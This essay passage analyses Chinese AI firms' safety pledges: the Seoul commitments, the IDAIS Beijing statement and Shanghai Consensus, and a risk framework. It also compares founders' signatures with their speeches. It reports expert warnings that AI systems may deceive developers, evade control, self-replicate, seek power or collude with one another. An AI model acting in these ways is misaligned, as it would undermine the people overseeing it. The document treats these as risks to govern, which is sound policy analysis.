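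Companies had a practical reason to sign, whatever they thought about the risks. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) presents the alliance's earlier work as a preview of regulation. Its working groups helped produce an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and the recommendations behind that pledge became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs the current commitments can prepare for similar rules and perhaps influence them. It also avoids being conspicuously absent from a list the industry ministry supports. The signatures are therefore good evidence that companies wanted to cooperate with the ministry, but rather poor evidence of how dangerous they think AI is.

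### Zhipu at Seoul

Zhipu had already made a more demanding promise abroad. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged for developers of the most advanced models.

Both sets of commitments include red-teaming, transparency and research on risk, and some of the wording is identical. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese version covers data and infrastructure more thoroughly and has a line on open-source models. But the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, which are levels of risk that a company decides in advance it will not accept, and on what it will do if a model reaches one. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the Seoul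 signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

This puts the Seoul commitments at least at step 3. They reach step 4 if one accepts Singer's description of their purpose as preventing catastrophic risks.

Singer suggests that the Chinese commitments left out red lines because officials wanted AI to help the economy and didn't want to seem to be overregulating AI. Having to get 17 competitors to agree on one text may also have kept it mild.

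The other Chinese companies' absence from Seoul doesn't prove that they objected. The organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer notes that those that stayed away were not necessarily uninterested. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later, so Zhipu may not have remained the only Chinese signatory.

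Companies that signed had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to carry out their main promises, and later that year AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs. Compliance was uneven elsewhere too, so this is weak evidence about Chinese companies in particular. Zhipu deserves some credit for accepting a standard that outsiders could check, but its signature was not evidence that it had the safeguards in place.

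### The Shanghai Consensus

The most serious statement that a serving Chinese founder signed in Shanghai came from a meeting of experts on 22–25 July 2025, just before that year's WAIC. The meeting was the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists and policy specialists from China and the West. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped host it.

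The resulting Shanghai Consensus warns that advanced AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", which is clearly step 4. Earlier statements in the series treated such dangers as mostly in the future, but this one adds that some existing systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' efforts to control them.

The Consensus makes three requests, as summarised in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Developers should have to test advanced models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Researchers should look for ways to build systems that are safe from the start. The first request would put real costs on a company like StepFun, whose co-founder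 Zhu Yibo signed the Consensus.

An executive nervous about how officials would react could have taken some comfort from the names alongside Zhu's. The 32 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, who both hold posts in the alliance behind the domestic commitments, also signed. The setting made signing easier too, since the meeting was about AI deception and Zhu had no product to launch there.

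Zhu may have signed the statement because he believed it. His signature doesn't show how strongly he agreed, because people often sign joint texts when they agree with most of the content. He also did not commit StepFun, which IDAIS lists as his affiliation. StepFun had not signed even the much milder domestic commitments.

Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, is the only other head of a Chinese company on the list. RealAI sells AI security products, so it benefits when customers take the dangers seriously. Two names are too few to show what the industry thinks, but they do show that a serving Chinese founder could publicly endorse a warning about loss of control in Shanghai that summer.

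The signatures don't show that WAIC made this possible. The conference opened and the Action Plan appeared the day after the meeting ended, and other Chinese executives had signed a similar warning 16 months earlier.

### Zhang Peng's signature and his speech

That earlier warning came from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The scientists proposed banning AI that can copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power or deceive its creators, along with AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Their stated aim was to prevent "catastrophic and existential risks". The signatories included Tian, ByteDance's head of research Li Hang, and Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng.

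Zhang signed this step 4 statement, but his speech at WAIC four months later scored 0. His colleague Tang Jie signed the next IDAIS statement, in Venice in September 2024, which described AI safety as a "global public good" and called for international emergency preparations. Tang's talk at AGI-Next in January 2026 also scored 0.

A chief executive can sign a joint statement without having to think of the words, unlike a speech. But some founders also spoke more boldly in Beijing. Concordia AI describes a June 2024 conference at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, where the heads of four large-model start-ups discussed safety. The chief executive of Baichuan compared AGI's potential to cause human extinction with that of nuclear bombs, a step 4 claim. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI mentioned that a model might end up "possessing its own intentions", which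 came closer to step 4 than his talks at WAIC in 2023 or at AGI-Next. Zhang drew attention to Zhipu's Seoul commitments.

These remarks are an important exception to the mild language Chinese company leaders used in most other settings. They came only weeks before WAIC 2024, where no Chinese company leader is on record above step 2. At least a few founders were willing to discuss grave risks, but they did so among researchers rather than at the conference the premier opened, which is the opposite of what the permission claim predicts. Officials may still have helped in a more general way. After the March meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and IDAIS reports that the officials were enthusiastic. But if this encouraged anyone, it did so before WAIC had published anything on governance.

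| Text | Date | Signatories from Chinese companies | Gravest danger named | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Beijing statement | March 2024 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) and Tian Tian (RealAI), among others | AI that copies itself, seeks power or deceives | 4 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Zhipu | Severe risks from advanced models | 3 or 4 |
| Domestic commitments | December 2024 | 17 companies, later 22 | "Uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | 2 |
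| Shanghai Consensus | July 2025 | Zhu Yibo (StepFun) and Tian Tian (RealAI) | AI that deceives people and escapes control | 4 |
| Revised domestic commitments | July 2025 | None listed in the text | Misuse in high-risk scenarios | 2, or 3 if this means weapons |

### A detailed framework and thin disclosures

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released at WAIC in July 2025, has much of what the domestic commitments lack. It guides developers of general-purpose models through identifying, measuring and reducing risks, and deciding who is responsible. It sets early warning signs and a red line for each danger, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, AI that conducts AI research without proper control, strategic deception, self-replication, and AI systems that collude with one another. This is step 4, in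 far more detail than any Chinese company leader is known to have given at the conference.

But the laboratory is state-backed, not a private company. The framework gave Chinese developers a detailed domestic example they could follow, but it doesn't show that any of them had adopted it. The laboratory also helped present the revised domestic commitments on the same day, so like CAICT, it was more specific about catastrophe in its own work than in the text meant for industry.

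Much less information is available on what the companies did. CAICT began collecting examples in March 2025, and by July the website had brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them fairly generic and said they gave little insight into any individual company's safety work. A reader can learn from such a summary that companies red-team their models without learning which dangers they looked for, what they found or whether a bad result ever delayed a release.

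CAICT said it would follow up with disclosures, testing and verification. This comparison excludes the companies' 2026 publications, so its record of compliance ends in 2025. At the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in April 2026, the experts warned that groups with limited technical skill could gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). A company that signed the domestic commitments could respond by publishing what its own models could help an attacker do, which would be much better evidence of its safety practice than signing another commitment.
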